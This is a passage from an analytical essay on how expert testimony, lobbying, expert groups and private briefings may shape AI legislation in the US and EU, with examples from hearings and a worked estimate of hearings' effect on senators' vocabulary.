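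Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the background message, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. If 10 per cent of offices responded to the background message and about 2,430 offices received each kind of message, about 311 would have responded to the expert information and 326 to the stories. A difference of 15 could easily arise by chance, so Schiff and Schiff reasonably conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, but not better.

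The ethical and economic messages were also equally effective. Offices in states with better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

The experiment shows that expert information can get a legislator's attention, but a click doesn't show that the information changed the wording of a law. An aide may have clicked, and hearings differ from emails because members can ask questions and opponents can reply. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment closer to lawmaking, in which randomly chosen state legislators received research on pending proposals. To test hearings in the same way, a committee would have to choose its witnesses, or the members who heard them, at random.

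### Other routes into a law

A lobbyist can send a drafter exact wording and explain it in private. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the previous September. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, and *Time* reported that some of the changes it wanted later appeared in the Parliament's text of the AI Act. The timing and content are consistent with OpenAI having influenced the text, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved alone.

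The European Commission's expert group is more likely to have shaped the AI Act than any witness at a hearing. Recital 27 cites the group's 2019 guidelines and repeats their principles, and the stop button in Article 14 appeared first in the group's checklist. The group included company employees, so expert advice and lobbying sometimes came from the same people. Standards bodies influence the law differently, by defining words that legislators leave vague, such as "robustness".

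Campaign groups can be involved before a bill exists. In California, a group that "sponsors" a bill has usually asked a legislator to introduce it and often supplies a draft. It may then send a witness to speak in favour. If the witness uses the same phrases as the bill, a text-matching program could treat the testimony as the source of the wording, even though the group wrote both.

Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the "Dear Colleague" letters that members of Congress send each other about legislation. They found that endorsements from well-connected groups helped bills attract co-sponsors early on, and that bills backed by more organisations were more likely to pass. These findings don't show who wrote the bills.

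Private briefings leave the least evidence. Sanders arranged one for senators of both parties on 16 September 2026, with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. According to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026), no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak.

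Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence at some point between early September and 23 September, when they introduced their bill. The timing suggests that one of the speakers may have proposed the change, but a lawyer may instead have noticed the problem while drafting. A public hearing would have left a transcript to check.

When a bill follows a hearing, the same incident may have prompted both. Sanders called his briefing partly because of the Hugging Face breach, Josh Hawley's subcommittee held its September hearing about attacks like it, and Ted Lieu cited the breach when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

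### Were their minds made up?

The sceptical view is that legislators hold hearings mainly to show voters where they stand. Hawley's record supports this view. In May 2023 he wanted people to be able to sue AI companies, and in September 2026, after more than three years of testimony, he was still asking why a company that breaks something shouldn't pay for it.

Sceptics can add that chairs choose the witnesses and that committees sometimes vote before the relevant experts speak. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) trace part of Congress's gridlock to a broader problem with how well the committee system can process information about policies. A committee that struggles to use what it hears may treat a hearing as a performance. The sceptics also have a strong case about wording, because the compute thresholds in American law might be the same even if Congress had held no AI hearings since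 2016.

Hawley is also the hardest case for the sceptics to explain. At that first hearing he doubted that a new agency would work, but four months later he and Blumenthal proposed an independent oversight body. He had heard Altman and Marcus argue for an agency, and may have changed his mind. Or he may have accepted the body so that he could work with Blumenthal, who would in return support the lawsuits Hawley wanted.

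People who think hearings matter can argue that witnesses mostly change which distinctions a legislator can make. In May 2023, Blumenthal took a warning about superhuman AI to be about jobs. By July he was talking about disasters that an AI might cause through mistakes rather than malice. Two years later, Neal Dunn could ask a witness about two particular experiments on a model's behaviour. This could affect what either member later proposed or opposed, even if he never copied a phrase into a bill.

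This kind of learning is most plausible when a subject is new. Dye's study of congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021 found that academics make up a larger share of witnesses when an issue is new. Later, think tanks and interest groups produce their own analysis in forms that politicians find easier to use. Party positions may also be less fixed at first. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Schiff, 2025) describes early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies to examine how that may change.

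But if Blumenthal understood more in July 2023 than in May, he did not necessarily learn it from a witness. On 30 May, between his two hearings, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction. Newspapers covered it widely, and Blumenthal's staff could have explained it to him.

A researcher could partly separate the two by comparing senators who attended the hearings with similar senators who did not:

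effect = (change among those who attended) − (change among those who did not)

Suppose that senators who attended the hearings used a term such as "red teaming" correctly in 2 of every 100 speeches on technology before the hearings and in 14 afterwards. Among senators who did not attend, the figure rose from 1 to 9. News and staff briefings reached both groups, so they would account for about 8 of the 12 extra uses among those who attended, and the hearings for about 4.

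The estimate would be too high if the senators who attended were already more interested in AI and would have learned faster anyway. It would help to test for this by checking whether the two groups were improving at the same rate before the first hearing, though few senators mentioned red teaming at all before ChatGPT. The estimate would be too low if senators who attended explained what they had heard to colleagues who didn't.
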